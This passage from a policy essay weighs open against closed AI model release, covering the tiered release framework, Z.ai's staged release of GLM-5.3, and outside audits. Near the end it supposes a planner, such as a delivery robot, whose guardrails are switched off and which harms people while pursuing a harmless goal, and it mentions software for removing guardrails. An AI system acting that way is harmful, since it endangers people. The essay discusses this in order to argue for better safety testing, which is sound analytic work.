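In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That same month, Hugging Face was broken into, and Ng accused the makers of closed models of lobbying to hamstring their open competitors.

LeCun's fear that a few companies will control everyone's information is common among supporters of open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for such models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A programmer who makes software for removing guardrails went further, telling NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will lock in their power forever.

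He has a point, since governments and AI companies can use their own models without the guardrails that apply to the public. This is also a problem for LeCun, because if openness is meant to stop anyone from deciding what other people's AI may do, then a minimum set of guardrails for everybody still concentrates power, although to a lesser degree.

Those who favour restrictions mostly want to slow the release of the most capable models. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned in August 2026 that open models with hacking skills close to the best would significantly accelerate the threat. Fasano and colleagues share this concern, though they acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Wroe doubts that 8.3 billion people with very powerful AI would settle into a stable balance, and fears a period of serious attacks before any balance was reached. He compares arguments like LeCun's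 to the claim that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun.

Wroe also rejects the choice between open release and control by a few companies. Instead of unrestricted access, he wants regulation by elected governments, which he thinks could share the benefits widely and more cautiously. This is a reasonable answer for people whose governments have some influence over AI companies. But a citizen of a small country would still depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing, which is why Gomes and others want models that nobody can withdraw.

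Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs NVIDIA, which sells the chips they run on. The test results are a better guide than either side's motives, and they support different policies for different models. There is little reason to restrict a model if even its worst version can't do much harm, but good reason to withhold one that could help someone start an epidemic.

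### Releasing on conditions

Tse and colleagues propose rules of this kind. Like OpenAI, they want developers to judge a model by the worst version an attacker could make of it. They sort models into three zones. Developers may release a green-zone model, whose risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow-zone model needs a staged or restricted release, such as access for approved researchers, and a red-zone model stays closed.

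Whether a model is acceptable to release depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in three years, if DNA companies check their orders by then and software makers repair flaws faster. It could also be acceptable as a closed model but not as an open one, because the company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse.

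Developers often compare a new open model with what people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the new model adds little, releasing it does little additional harm. But small increases can compound. If each release is 5% more capable than the last, ten releases increase capability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though no single release stands out as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

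Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company first gave the model only to selected security partners and held the weights back for two weeks because of the risk of cyberattacks. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, as in the earlier example, they would repair about 8% in two weeks. The delay was better than none, but once Z.ai had published the weights, everyone had the same access as they would have had without it.

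Z.ai also decided for itself when the model was safe enough to release. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and faces competitors has reasons to judge it leniently, and nobody can reverse a mistaken release. Audits by outside testers with full access to the weights would help, and Tse and colleagues recommend them. LeCun could support such audits without giving up much, because an auditor who can delay a release has far less power than a company that controls what everybody's assistant may say.

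Tse and colleagues exclude from their framework the risk that people lose control of an AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right for language models, but the omission is important for objective-driven systems. LeCun's guardrails are also meant to keep a capable planner from harming people while it pursues a harmless goal. If someone switches them off to make a delivery robot faster, the robot may become dangerous even though nobody intended it. A test of the worst version should therefore include ordinary tasks as well as criminal ones.

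Such a test would be fairly easy to run on a finished planner. The developer could set the guardrail weights to zero, give the system harmful and harmless goals in a simulation, and see what it does. Someone who publishes only a design has no finished system to test. They could build the largest version they can afford and publish the design if that version is harmless without its guardrail. But others may train a much larger version from the same paper, and the test would reveal little about what that version could do.
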